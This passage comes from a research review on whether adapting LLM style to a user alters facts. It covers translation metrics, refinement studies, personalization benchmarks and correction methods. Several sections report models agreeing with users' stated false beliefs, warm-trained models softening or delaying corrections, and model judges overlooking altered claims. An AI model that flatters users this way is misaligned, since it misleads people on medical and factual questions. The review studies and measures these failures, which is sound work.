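Standard COMET needs a reference translation, and the researchers used the target translator's own version. A model that imitates this translator well will produce text closer to the reference, which should raise its score even if the translation is no more accurate. So if COMET stays level while the style moves toward the target, this resemblance may be offsetting a loss of accuracy.

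Examples in the paper's appendix show that this could happen. In a passage from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a character looks at a picture of a bow with a citron hanging from it, next to a short prophetic poem. The plain translation by Gemma 2 2B covers the whole poem but replaces both the citron and the pomegranate flowers with plum blossoms. Its COMET score is 0.49.

With 20 samples in the prompt, the same model stopped halfway through the poem. It left out the prophecy about a meeting with a tiger and the lines comparing the later springs with the first. Its COMET score rose to 0.65, and the classifier labeled the output a successful imitation. The steered translation also scored 0.65, but it covers the whole poem and fixes two errors, the fruit and the flowers.

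The translation made with the written guidelines had "blooming durian flowers" in place of the pomegranate, and still scored at least 0.60. The reference can also differ from the source. In the Chinese text that the models received, the tiger meets a rhinoceros-like beast, but both human translators wrote "hare", presumably because they worked from another edition. A translation that correctly uses "rhinoceros" is therefore less similar to the reference than one that uses "hare".

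Shorter passages have similar problems. In *Pinocchio*, the hungry hero starts to yawn, alone in a stable. When Gemma 2 9B followed written guidelines, it added that "his tummy rumbled", which is in neither the Italian nor the target translation. The classifier still labelled the result as the target translator's style, and it scored 0.80 on COMET, the same as the plain version. In Stefan Zweig's *Beware of Pity*, a speaker addresses "Herr Leutnant". The plain translation has "Lieutenant", but the steered one has "sir", which omits his rank. The steered version scored 0.79 on COMET, up from 0.76 for the plain one.

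The researchers chose these passages to illustrate how the methods differ, so they can't be used to estimate how often errors occur. But the passages show that the COMET score can stay stable even when translations omit or invent details, and that steering can correct a mistake, as it did with the citron.

A better test is possible with this data because each book has two human translations. An evaluator could steer the model toward one translator's style and score the output against the other's translation. Resembling the first translator's style would then do little to raise the score. That score would still combine accuracy with fluency, so the evaluator should also check a sample of the output against a list of what the source says.

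### Polishing with and without the source

*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) scored accuracy and style separately. Models translated literary texts in seven language pairs, then revised the translations up to four times. The revisions aimed at generally better prose rather than one user's taste, so this isn't strictly personalization. But it resembles a user asking for a translation and then asking the model to make it read better.

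In the main condition, the model received the source and the whole translation, and revised one segment at a time. In another condition, it received only the translation, with instructions to improve the text without changing the meaning.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet served as the judge and marked errors in MQM categories. Each minor error lowered the score by 1 point per 1,000 tokens, each major error by 3 and each critical error by 5. The table shows how the scores had changed after four rounds.

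| Model | Accuracy, with source | Fluency, with source | Accuracy, without source | Fluency, without source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.2 | +2.6 | −3.8 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.4 | +2.6 | −2.9 | +3.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +2.8 | +1.7 | −8.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.6 | +2.4 | −6.3 | +2.3 |

DeepSeek-V3's loss of 3.8 points equals about four extra minor errors per 1,000 tokens, or slightly more than one major error. All four models lost much more accuracy when they couldn't see the source, despite the instruction to keep the meaning. DeepSeek-V3 gained about as much fluency with the source as without it, so the fluency gain didn't require a loss of accuracy.

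One likely reason is that a translation can be ambiguous where the source isn't. Suppose a French novel uses *avocat* to mean a lawyer, and the first translation has "advocate". A model that sees only the English might change this to "supporter", which is one meaning of "advocate" but not what the French means. The model also can't restore a sentence that the first translation left out.

DeepSeek-V3 lost most of its accuracy in the first round, when it fell by 2.7 points. GPT-OSS-120B lost 5.2 points in the first round and kept losing accuracy after that, especially in the third. An overall score can rise even when accuracy falls. After four rounds without the source, Qwen3-235B's overall score was 1.9 points higher than at the start, but its accuracy was 2.9 points lower.

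These scores depend on a model judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Kaliutau found that judges overlook altered claims more often when the surrounding prose has also changed. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet does too, accuracy may have fallen more than the table shows.

### What professional translators found

Tan and colleagues also had professional translators mark errors in more than a million words of translations by four models. The translators rated revisions made when the models had the source text, but not those made without it, so their ratings can't confirm the 3.8-point loss.

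| Model | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology | Overall impression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 | +1.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 | +3.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 | +2.0 |

The professional translators' overall ratings rose for all four models, even though the translators had just marked the errors and average accuracy fell for three of the models. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, had by far the least accurate first translations, so it had more errors to correct. The declines in accuracy are small, and the paper doesn't report whether they are larger than chance would produce.

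Polishing did better in a second human test. Professional translators compared DeepSeek-V3's first translation with its fourth revision, using passages of 200 to 300 words in German and Spanish. In 102 comparisons, they judged the revision more accurate 51 times and the first version more accurate 16 times, with 35 ties. For fluency, they rated the revision higher 78 times and the first version higher twice.

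The accuracy result came almost entirely from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of the 40 comparisons that were not ties. In German it won 14 of 27, about what chance would give. The revision may have corrected errors in Spanish, or translators may have found the smoother version more accurate because it read better. The error marks also covered five other language pairs, so the two human tests don't necessarily contradict each other.

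### Why polishing favors fluency

Tan and colleagues looked for an explanation in the probabilities that DeepSeek-V3 assigns to its own translations. For a source x and a translation y with |y| tokens, they calculated two scores:

s(y) = (1/|y|) log p(y)

s(y | x) = (1/|y|) log p(y | x)

The first, s(y), measures how probable the translation is as a text in its own language. The second, s(y | x), measures how probable it is given the source. After four rounds of revision, the text was more typical of its language but harder to predict from the source. The average probability per token rose by about 6% on the first measure (s(y) rose by 0.057) and fell by about 16% on the second (s(y | x) fell by 0.175).

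This result fits the idea that polishing makes a translation more like what the model would write anyway. It doesn't show that the meaning changed, because a free but accurate translation is also harder to predict from the source than a literal one. And because the model wrote the first translation by choosing the most probable token at each step, given the source, almost any rewording would lower s(y | x), even one that corrected an error.

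The location of the edits is clearer evidence that the revision didn't target mistakes. The model changed about 21% of the words, and the probabilities it had originally given them were no better than chance at predicting which ones it changed. If the revision had targeted mistakes, the model should have changed low-probability words more often.

Translation quality also depends on which model makes the revisions. When the much smaller Qwen2.5 14B revised DeepSeek-V3's translations, the overall score fell by 9.8 points in the first round. A service that translated with a strong model and adjusted the style with a cheap one might therefore lose much of the benefit of the strong model. The score measures overall quality, so it doesn't show how much of the loss was in accuracy.

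### Do smoother translations drift further from the source?

If translating into natural prose generally reduced accuracy, the most natural translations in a large collection should tend to be the least accurate. Griebel and Underwood (2026) tested this in *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation*, using 130,486 translated paragraphs from 106 novels in 16 languages. The translations came from humans, Google Translate and TranslateGemma, an open translation model.

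They measured fluency by replacing each word with its part of speech and training a classifier to distinguish translated English from novels originally written in English. The classifier was right 76% of the time. A paragraph scored higher for fluency the less its grammar looked like a translation. They measured faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, the version of COMET that needs no reference translation.

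The correlation between fluency and faithfulness was only −0.037, but paragraph length was hiding part of it. Longer paragraphs had lower scores on both measures, with correlations of −0.157 for fluency and −0.264 for COMET-KIWI. This makes the two measures rise and fall together for a reason that has nothing to do with how the translator worked. The formula for a partial correlation removes the effect of length, L, from the relationship between fluency, F, and COMET-KIWI, K:

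ρ(F, K given L) = (ρ_FK − ρ_FL × ρ_KL) ÷ √((1 − ρ_FL²)(1 − ρ_KL²))

With the unrounded values, this gives (−0.0374 − 0.0413) ÷ 0.953, or about −0.083. The correlation was strongest, at −0.125, in paragraphs of 61 to 100 words. It was −0.078 for human translators and −0.051 for Google Translate, but slightly positive for TranslateGemma, at 0.013.

Even the adjusted correlation, −0.083, is very weak. Its square is 0.007, so a paragraph's rank on one measure accounts for less than 1% of the variation in its rank on the other. By this measure, a translator who aims for natural English doesn't have to give up much accuracy.

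The correlation might not reflect accuracy at all. Griebel and Underwood point out that COMET-KIWI may give higher scores to wording and sentence structure close to the source. A freer translation would then score lower even if it kept every commitment. This could happen with the *Pinocchio* line about seawater, where the freer translation was more faithful.

They checked COMET-KIWI by translating TranslateGemma's English back into the original language and comparing the result with the source. Translations with higher scores came closer to the source when translated back. But a literal translation should also be easier to turn back into the original wording, so this check can't distinguish accuracy from literalness.

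The fluency measure has its own bias. The novels originally written in English date from 1800 to 1930, so a modern translation could get a low score just because its grammar is modern. This may help explain why human translations, many of them probably old, more often looked like original English than the machine translations did.

The correlations also compare translations of different source paragraphs, and some paragraphs may be harder than others to translate both naturally and accurately. The corpus has at least two human translations of each paragraph, so comparing translations of the same paragraph would show whether the smoother one tends to be less accurate.

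### What readers prefer

People who read a translation for pleasure usually don't see the original. Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026), in *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, asked 15 avid readers to compare human and machine translations of excerpts from 15 recent French, Polish and Japanese novels. For the machine versions, agents using GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 translated, reviewed and revised each excerpt.

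Readers first read a human and a machine translation of an excerpt of about 8,000 words, and preferred the human one in 19 of 30 comparisons, a difference that could be due to chance. When they then compared the translations in passages of about 300 words, they chose the human one in 522 of 772 comparisons (68%). Preferences varied greatly between books, and for one novel readers chose the machine translation in 88% of passages.

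The machine translations scored higher than the human ones on all the automatic measures. Their average COMET-KIWI score was 0.760, compared with 0.722 for the human translations. Across passages, though, COMET-KIWI scores correlated negatively with the readers' choices (rank correlation −0.318). On LiTransProQA, a model judge, the machine translations scored 0.996 and the human ones 0.920. But the agents had used a modified version of LiTransProQA to review their drafts, so the machine translations' high score is unsurprising.

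One reader's comment shows how readers can prefer a translation for reasons other than accuracy. In a passage from a novel by Wiesław Myśliwski, the machine translation has "his legs refuse obedience and his eyes no longer come together in seeing." The human translator wrote that "your legs won't do what they're told to" and that the eyes "can't make out the world". The reader understood both but found the human version much easier and more natural. The machine version may well be closer to the Polish wording, and if COMET-KIWI favors literal translations, passages like this would help explain why its scores didn't match the readers' preferences.

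The experiment can't show which translations were more accurate, because nobody asked the readers to compare them with the source. Some of their choices concerned content. For example, readers preferred "bento containers" to "plastic containers", but they couldn't know from the English alone which the author had described. Their beliefs about who had translated the text may also have influenced their choices. In 28 of 30 comparisons they thought the version they preferred was the human one, but they correctly identified the machine translation in only 17.

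Ferstler and colleagues chose books whose English translations appeared in 2025 or 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had seen them in training. The personalization experiment used well-known books, some with translations published decades ago. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B toward one translator of *Pinocchio*, its version of the stable scene opened with the same five words as that translator's, "The stable was then shut", where the plain version has "Meanwhile, the stable was closed". This may be a coincidence, but a steered model could also be recalling parts of a published translation. Some of its accuracy would then come from the human translator, which couldn't happen with a new book.

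The preference for human translations also affects how to interpret the two versions of COMET. When a model imitates a human translator, standard COMET will tend to score the imitation higher if that translator's version is the reference. A fall in standard COMET would therefore be strong evidence that the imitation had made the translation worse. COMET-KIWI may score the imitation lower because it moves away from literal machine prose, so a stable COMET-KIWI score would be fairly good evidence that the translation had not become worse. The personalization experiment reports only standard COMET, and a stable score there is much weaker evidence that the translation is no worse.

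## Does adapting to a user change the facts in a model's answers?

Researchers test this by asking a model factual questions with and without information about the user, then checking its answers against the correct ones. Accuracy falls severely in some studies and hardly at all in others, partly because the studies gave the models very different kinds of information.

These results are indirect evidence about style, because a user's history contains beliefs and topics as well as a way of writing. Suppose a user who writes in short, blunt sentences has often told a model that antibiotics cure colds. If the model later gives this user a blunt and wrong answer about colds, the bluntness probably didn't cause the error, since the model may have repeated the user's belief. Old chats can also cause errors without containing anything false. If a user often discusses thermometers, a model might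 take a question about the planet Mercury to be about the metal.

A researcher could separate these causes by rewriting one history in several styles and writing histories about several topics in one style. None of the main studies does this, but one comes close by training models to be warmer without giving them any information about a user.

### Old chats that resemble the question

Sun and colleagues call a wrong answer a personalization-induced hallucination if the model answers correctly without the user's information. The definition doesn't mention style, so it applies whether the model picked up the user's tone, a false belief or an irrelevant topic.

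The PFQABench benchmark has 1,000 questions for 500 users with long chat histories. Half depend on what the user has said before. The other half are factual and have the same answer for everybody. The factual questions come from two collections of questions that require combining several facts, such as who directed a film and where that person was born.

Sun and colleagues wanted factual questions that a user's history would make harder. For each past chat, they retrieved the ten questions closest to it in meaning. They ranked these by similarity and by how often they were retrieved across the user's chats, kept the top 100 for each user, and drew one. They don't describe selecting questions on which the history had already misled a model, which would have guaranteed a high error rate, but choosing questions similar to past chats still favors confusing cases. Ordinary users also ask about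 things they have never discussed before, so the benchmark can't show how often personalization causes errors in everyday use.

When the prompt included retrieved chats, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 8.8% of the factual questions correctly. Qwen2.5 7B answered 40.4% correctly and Qwen2.5 14B 30.0%. Accuracy fell further as the researchers added more of the history. The main results don't include scores without any history, so we can't tell exactly how much the chats cost. A repair method that cancels the history's effect inside the model raised all three scores to about 80%, which suggests that the cost was large. (That is also a surprisingly high score for small models answering such questions from memory, so the test questions may have been easier for them than the description implies.)

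The prompt may have caused many of the errors. The model is asked to answer "based on the relevant chat history", but the history doesn't contain the answer. A model that followed this instruction might reply that the answer isn't there. The model judge would mark this reply as wrong, even though it contains no false statement.

Sun and colleagues attribute the errors to an overlap between personal and factual information inside the model. As evidence, they compared Llama 3.1 8B's final-layer activations, averaged over each answer, with and without the history. The averages were less similar when the personalized answer was wrong than when it was right (p < 0.001). But one would expect this whatever caused the errors, because if an answer changes from "Vienna" to "Prague", its activations will change too.

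Sun and colleagues also tested whether personalized answers would harm people who learn from them, using two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, in place of human learners. Each played a curious middle-school student who questioned a larger model, the teacher, until everything was clear. They removed the questions that a learner could already answer and used 100 of the rest. Averaged across teacher-learner pairs, the learners' accuracy was 10.5% lower when the teacher was personalized.

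However, the two kinds of teacher received different instructions. The ordinary teacher had to be factual, answer in detail and explain each step as if to a beginner, while the personalized one had to answer concisely from the chat history. Learners would presumably learn less from short answers even if the history were harmless, so the experiment can't show how much of the 10.5% came from personalization.

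### Preferences without beliefs

Okite, Deng and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating style in *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation*. They added a stated preference, such as for concise answers or practical examples, to multiple-choice questions from three standard tests. The user has no history and expresses no belief about the subject.

The breakage rate is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong when the prompt includes the preference. It was 5.0% for GPT-4.1, 5.1% for GPT-4.1-mini and about 5% for Llama 3.3 70B, but 11.5% for GPT-4o-mini and 26% for Mistral 7B. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones from the same family.

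The breakage rate ignores wrong answers that become right. A second measure includes them:

variation = 1 − (questions right both times ÷ questions right at least once)

For GPT-4.1, the variation was above 8%. Suppose the model got 100 questions right without a preference and still got 95 of them right with one. For the variation to exceed 8%, more than 103 questions must have been right at least once, since 95/103 is about 0.92. The preference would therefore also have turned more than three wrong answers into right ones, reducing the net loss from five questions to less than two.

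Some of the broken answers may have nothing to do with style. Okite and colleagues also tried preferences that were irrelevant to the questions, such as ones about travel and shopping. Most models broke about as many answers as before. The exception was Janus, a version of Mistral 7B with further training on preferences, whose breakage rate rose by 20%. A travel preference doesn't call for a different style of answer to a science question, so this suggests that almost any extra text in the prompt will change some answers.

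On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, preferences for clear or concise answers did the least damage, and preferences for context or practical examples did more. Okite and colleagues conjecture that the second kind makes models overthink short, simple questions. Brevity can also do harm, because a model may skip a step in its reasoning to keep an answer short. On MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, Okite and colleagues found no consistent pattern.

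### Random personas and a false belief

In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) found that personalization had almost no effect on factual answers. They gave nine models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 499 philosophy questions and 500 law questions. In each prompt, the user claimed to "strongly believe" a wrong answer. Half of the prompts also included a persona, a description of the user with a randomly chosen age, education, income and personality.

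Nearly all the loss of accuracy came from the user's false belief. It lowered accuracy on philosophy by an average of 14 percentage points without a persona and 15 with one, and on law by 15 and 16. Adding a persona made no significant difference to how often eight of the nine models agreed with the false belief in philosophy. The same was true of seven models in law, where the only significant change that Kelley and Riedl describe was an improvement in Mistral Small 3.2, which agreed with the false belief 67.8% of the time without a persona and 57.2% with one.

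These results don't contradict the other two studies, because the three tests are so different.

| Study | Information about the user | Relation to the question | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Chats from a long history | Similar in meaning | Free text |
| Okite and colleagues | Stated preferences | Mostly about presentation | One of several options |
| Kelley and Riedl | A random persona and a false belief | Persona unrelated, belief about the answer | A single letter |

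A random persona is unlikely to make a model get a question about criminal procedure wrong, and a model that answers with a single letter can't make its answer softer or friendlier. The test also has no condition with a persona but no false belief, so it doesn't show whether a persona alone affects accuracy.

Personas had much larger effects on open-ended responses. Kelley and Riedl had a model judge compare personal advice written with and without a persona. It rated the personalized advice more tentative in 70.0% of comparisons, but more accepting of the user's view of the problem in only 26.8%. So the personas changed what the advice said and made the models more likely to challenge the user.

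On a Reddit forum, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Personas made model responses to 250 of these posts more sympathetic and tentative, but did not consistently change how much blame they placed on the user.

In debates, personas made models more open to the user's position. A passage about Washington, D.C. had no such effect on the one model that received it, so extra text alone doesn't explain the change. The judge's instructions define openness as hedging and lower confidence, so personas also made the models sound less certain.

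### Warmth without a user

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) ran the closest test of tone alone, reported in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies in 1,617 conversations with people so that they sounded warmer but kept their exact meaning, content and factual accuracy. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: Llama 8B, Llama 70B, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o.

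The warm models made more errors than the original models on all four tests. The error rate rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The average increase was 7.43 points after adjusting for differences between models and tests.

The abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. In the university's announcement, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) write that warmth makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The highest figures presumably come from individual models under the hardest conditions. The average gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief.

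Some of these errors may be less obvious than a false statement. A summary from the Oxford Internet Institute, also titled *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), gives the example of a user who asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack. Most models confirm that this is a hoax, but a warmer one might begin by calling coughing "an interesting response". That phrase isn't strictly false, but it delays the correction, which a frightened user needs first.

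Training on any new data can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on cold versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The cold models were consistently more accurate than the warm ones, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The warm models' answers were also shorter than the originals, but adjusting for length only reduced the average increase in errors from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

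The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU and on mathematics problems, except that Llama 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Evidently there was no general loss of knowledge. MMLU is a multiple-choice test, while the four tests on which the warm models made more errors asked for free text, in which a model can soften a correction or go along with a mistake. This difference in format may be another reason Kelley and Riedl found so little effect on questions that required a single letter.

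The training replies are a weak point in this experiment. Ibrahim and colleagues compared only 50 of the 3,667 rewritten replies with the originals. Belem and colleagues found that even a plain paraphrase often changes how certain a claim sounds. If GPT-4o softened corrections or dropped warnings to make the replies warmer, the models would have learned to do that along with the friendly tone. Asking for warmth would still have caused the resulting errors, but better training data might prevent them.

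### Would neutral training have done the same damage?

The cold control also changes the model's tone, so it doesn't show what happens after training with no change of tone. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues added that comparison in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (October 2026). They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same public collection, about ten times as many as in the original study. They trained one version of each model on the original replies and another on warm rewrites.

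The table shows the percentage of correct answers on three of the tests that both studies used. Each cell gives the score before training, after neutral training and after warm training.

| Model | Common misconceptions | Trivia | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 / 65 / 65 | 66 / 64 / 60 | 59 / 57 / 56 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82 / 73 / 76 | 54 / 49 / 45 | 66 / 63 / 62 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73 / 70 / 71 | 49 / 35 / 44 | 68 / 58 / 59 |

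Neutral training lowered the score by an average of 6.3 points across the nine cells, and warm training lowered it by 5.9. The conversations caused the loss even without warmth, but a researcher who hadn't trained a neutral version would have blamed warmth. Shi and colleagues suggest that long, casual chats prepare a model poorly for tests made up of single factual questions.

This weakens the earlier result for Llama 8B and Mistral Small, which had no cold control. It is weaker evidence against the result for the three other models, because training them on the same conversations in a cold style did little harm. Small models may be easier to damage, and a training set ten times as large could do more damage. Shi and colleagues also tested misconceptions and medicine with multiple-choice versions of the questions, which may not show how warmth affects free-text answers. Their neutral version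 is also an imperfect control, because a model rewrote the warm replies but not the neutral ones.

Their experiments with prompts provide some evidence that warmth does reduce accuracy. An instruction to be warm, taken from the earlier study, lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia from 73.2% to 62.0%. This test involved no training, so unsuitable training data can't explain the drop. Some of the drop may come from the scoring, which required answers to match the expected wording and could have penalized friendly padding.

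The same instruction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on mathematics problems from 39.0% to 64.6%, perhaps because a detailed prompt led the model to reason more carefully. But it halved the model's score on medical reasoning, from 43.4% to 21.7%. Neither change would be visible in an average over all tasks.

A user's mood can also change an answer, even when nobody has asked for a different tone. When Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to factual questions, the untrained Llama model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, and the model sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. In a product that remembers its users, an evaluator could easily blame the friendly style for an error that the user's own words had caused.

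Shi and colleagues also trained the three models on a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. After training on warm replies, the models' scores on misconceptions, trivia and medical questions changed by no more than 3 points. But their scores fell from 50% to 27%, from 31% to 22% and from 68% to 55% on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. All three models scored higher on this test when trained on replies whose tone depended on the task, so constant warmth may be part of the problem. The smaller data set had no neutral version, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from the warmth and how much from the training itself.

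## What keeps the content fixed while the style changes?

In most of the question-answering experiments, the model worked out the facts and the style at the same time. One remedy is to have it answer first, without any information about the user, and then change the style.

### Answering first and styling afterwards

Okite and colleagues built one such method, Pref-Aligner. A model first answers the question without seeing the user's preference. The same model then receives the question, its first answer and the preference, with instructions to adjust the answer "without re-answering the original query" and to return it unchanged if the preference is irrelevant. For a user who likes straightforward explanations, the second step might cut a worked solution down to its result. Okite and colleagues expected fewer errors because editing a finished answer should be easier than writing one that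 is both correct and in the right style.

The table compares the usual single step with the two-step method. Breakage is the percentage of answers that became wrong, and style failure is the percentage that didn't follow the preference. Both percentages cover only the questions that the model answered correctly without a preference.

| Model | Breakage, one step | Breakage, two steps | Style failures, one step | Style failures, two steps |
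|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.6 | 1.1 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.8 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 | 7.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 17.3 | 14.9 | 12.9 | 5.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 16.4 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 26.1 |
| Janus 7B | 21.9 | 5.2 | 19.5 | 87.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.3 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 4.2 |

The method worked well for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B, which lost far fewer correct answers and followed the preference almost as often as before. Qwen3 and Janus also lost fewer correct answers, but they often failed to apply the style. A method that returned every answer unchanged would lose no correct answers. Okite and colleagues report an average improvement of 25%, but their main comparison covers only the first four models in the table.

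Mistral 7B, by contrast, followed the preference more often but lost more correct answers, which supports the objection that a second styling step can change the content. All of the extra losses were on MMLU, the test of academic subjects, where breakage rose from 27.3% to 40.8%. On TruthfulQA, breakage fell from 20.5% to 8.9%.

The change of style doesn't seem to be the cause, though. Okite and colleagues also ran the two-step method with five irrelevant preferences, including one for vegan skincare. The second step should have returned every answer unchanged, but Mistral 7B's breakage was again 30.9%, and every other model's was within 0.2 points of its figure in the table. Either copying alone damages some answers, or the models' first answers differed from those in the baseline. If copying is the problem, developers could avoid some of the damage by skipping the second step when no preference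 applies.

The two-step method was also better at finding the one relevant preference among irrelevant ones. With five irrelevant preferences in the prompt, Mixtral's style failures fell from 35.2% with one step to 5.3% with two.

Simpler changes to the prompt gave mixed results. For Llama 3.3 70B, breakage was 5.8% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, 8.0% when it included examples of good answers, and 6.0% when the model had to criticize and revise its own answer. None improved on the original 5.6%. But self-criticism lowered Mistral 7B's breakage to 18.7% with no increase in style failures, so for that model it beat the two-step method.

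Breakage counts only changes to the chosen option. If the second step changed "may cause" to "causes" in the explanation but kept the correct option, the answer would still count as correct. Llama's 1.1% therefore doesn't show that the rewriting preserved the rest of the content. Okite and colleagues also tried the method on free-form mathematics problems, where it lowered Llama 3.1 8B's breakage from 23.8% to 9.4% and its style failures from 46.6% to 7.6%. Those answers are right or wrong, so this doesn't test whether the rewriting preserves hedges either.

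### Going back to the neutral answer

In *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) added a check after the styling step. They were concerned that models answer the same factual question better or worse depending on who the user claims to be.

The method first finds words in the question that describe the user, such as "I am a high school student", and a model decides whether each one affects the answer. For example, "Jewish" has to stay in a question about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males, but the student's level of education can be removed. The model then answers the question without the irrelevant details, producing a neutral answer. In an optional third stage, it adapts the presentation to the user, and a verification step compares the result with the neutral answer. If the meaning differs, the user gets the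 neutral answer.

The first two stages reduced the differences between 18 kinds of user by an average of 77%, though most of the differences were small to begin with. On TruthfulQA, for example, Llama 3.3 70B's scores for the different kinds of user were an average of 0.89 percentage points from their mean before the method was applied and 0.15 points after. Accuracy with the method was 80.5%, about the same as the 80.3% when the question contained no personal details.

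Removing details can change a question's meaning. Two of the researchers checked 500 rewritten questions and approved 98.8% of them, but one of the errors changed "What does it mean when a woman has short hair?" into a question about a person with short hair.

Zhang and colleagues tested the third stage by adapting answers for high-school students and for people with PhDs. They measured style with the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the schooling a text requires. Simply instructing the model to adapt its style increased the difference in reading level between the two groups' answers, but on two of the three tests it also increased the difference in quality. With the neutral answer and the check, the reading levels still differed substantially, but the quality stayed nearly equal.

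This is encouraging, but the quality measure is narrow. It measures the gap between the two groups, so a method that made both sets of answers equally bad would score perfectly. On two of the tests, it also depends only on which option the model chose, so the score wouldn't change if the explanation for a high-school student left out an important exception.

Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the check rejected a styled answer, and every rejection leaves the user without the requested style. They also don't report how often the check missed a change. This matters because Kaliutau's experiment showed that a model judge can be quite lenient when it only has to decide whether two texts mean the same thing.

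### Correcting the model's activations

Some evidence suggests that a user's personal details don't erase the model's internal information about which answers are true. Zhang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell true answers from false ones using Llama 3.3 70B's activations. The classifier was right 86% to 87% of the time for every kind of user, while the accuracy of the model's written answers varied by up to 3.8 points. If that information is still there, adjusting the activations might restore the correct answer.

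Sun and colleagues try to do this with a method called Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS). They first choose a layer of the model. They run questions with and without the user's history and, at each layer, calculate the perplexity of the correct answer, which is high when the model gives that answer a low probability. The effect of the history at a layer is

Δ = |perplexity with history − perplexity without history| ÷ perplexity with history

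They calculate this for factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history, and for personal questions that it could answer only with the history. They then choose the layer where the history has the largest and most consistent effect across both kinds of question.

Next, they train a detector on the activations at that layer, using the same two kinds of question. For each new question, the detector outputs a number p between 0 and 1, which estimates the risk that the history is distorting a factual answer.

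The correction depends on p. Let h be the activations without the history and v the shift that the history causes, so that the personalized activations are h′ = h + v. The hard version of FPPS removes the shift whenever p reaches a threshold:

h′ − v

The soft version always makes an adjustment, whose size depends on p:

h′ + γ(p − 0.5)s

γ sets the strength. The vector s is the average activation for factual questions that the model answers correctly without the history, minus the average for personal questions that it answers correctly only with the history. The adjustment pushes the model toward factual answering when p is above 0.5 and toward using the history when p is below 0.5. A mixed version uses the soft adjustment below the threshold and removes the shift entirely above it.

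The table shows the results when the prompt included retrieved chats. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers to factual questions, then to questions about the user.

| Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 / 35.6 | 40.4 / 35.6 | 30.0 / 38.8 |
| Hard | 80.8 / 25.6 | 80.8 / 31.6 | 80.8 / 34.0 |
| Soft | 31.2 / 36.0 | 43.6 / 35.2 | 32.8 / 37.6 |
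| Mixed | 80.4 / 34.8 | 79.2 / 33.6 | 80.0 / 36.0 |

The hard version restored factual accuracy but lowered scores on personal questions by 4 to 10 points. The soft version preserved the personal answers but barely improved factual accuracy, except on Llama. The mixed version nearly matched the better of the two on both kinds of question, and its factual accuracy stayed about the same however much history the prompt contained. In the simulated lessons, where personalized teachers had lowered the learners' accuracy by 10.5%, the mixed version raised it by 7.0%.

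These gains are large, but they provide little evidence about style. Because h′ = h + v, subtracting v gives h, the activations the model would have had without the history. The hard correction therefore in effect switches personalization off for questions the detector flags, and the answer presumably loses the user's preferred tone too. Sun and colleagues don't measure this. Their personal questions test whether the model knows things about the user, not whether it writes the way the user likes.

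The detector's task is also fairly easy, since every question in the benchmark is either factual or about the user. The detector may have learned only to tell these two kinds apart. A request such as "explain antibiotics the way you usually explain things to me" requires both facts and the user's history, and it's unclear how the detector would handle it.

FPPS needs access to the model's activations, so users of closed models like ChatGPT can't apply it. The company that runs the model could, but internal corrections aren't always better than plain instructions. When Cho and colleagues used a steering vector to undo a side effect of a style, the vector weakened the style more than an added instruction did.

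### Checking a styled text against its source

All of these methods are for answering questions. When a model rewrites a source, the content already exists, so whether it stays the same depends entirely on the styling step. The following procedure combines precautions from the earlier experiments, but nobody has tested the combination.

1. Decide which changes the writer may make, and list the source's commitments before reading any output.
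2. Keep the source in the prompt while the model changes the style. (Models that polished translations without seeing the source lost much more accuracy.) With activation steering, start at a low strength.
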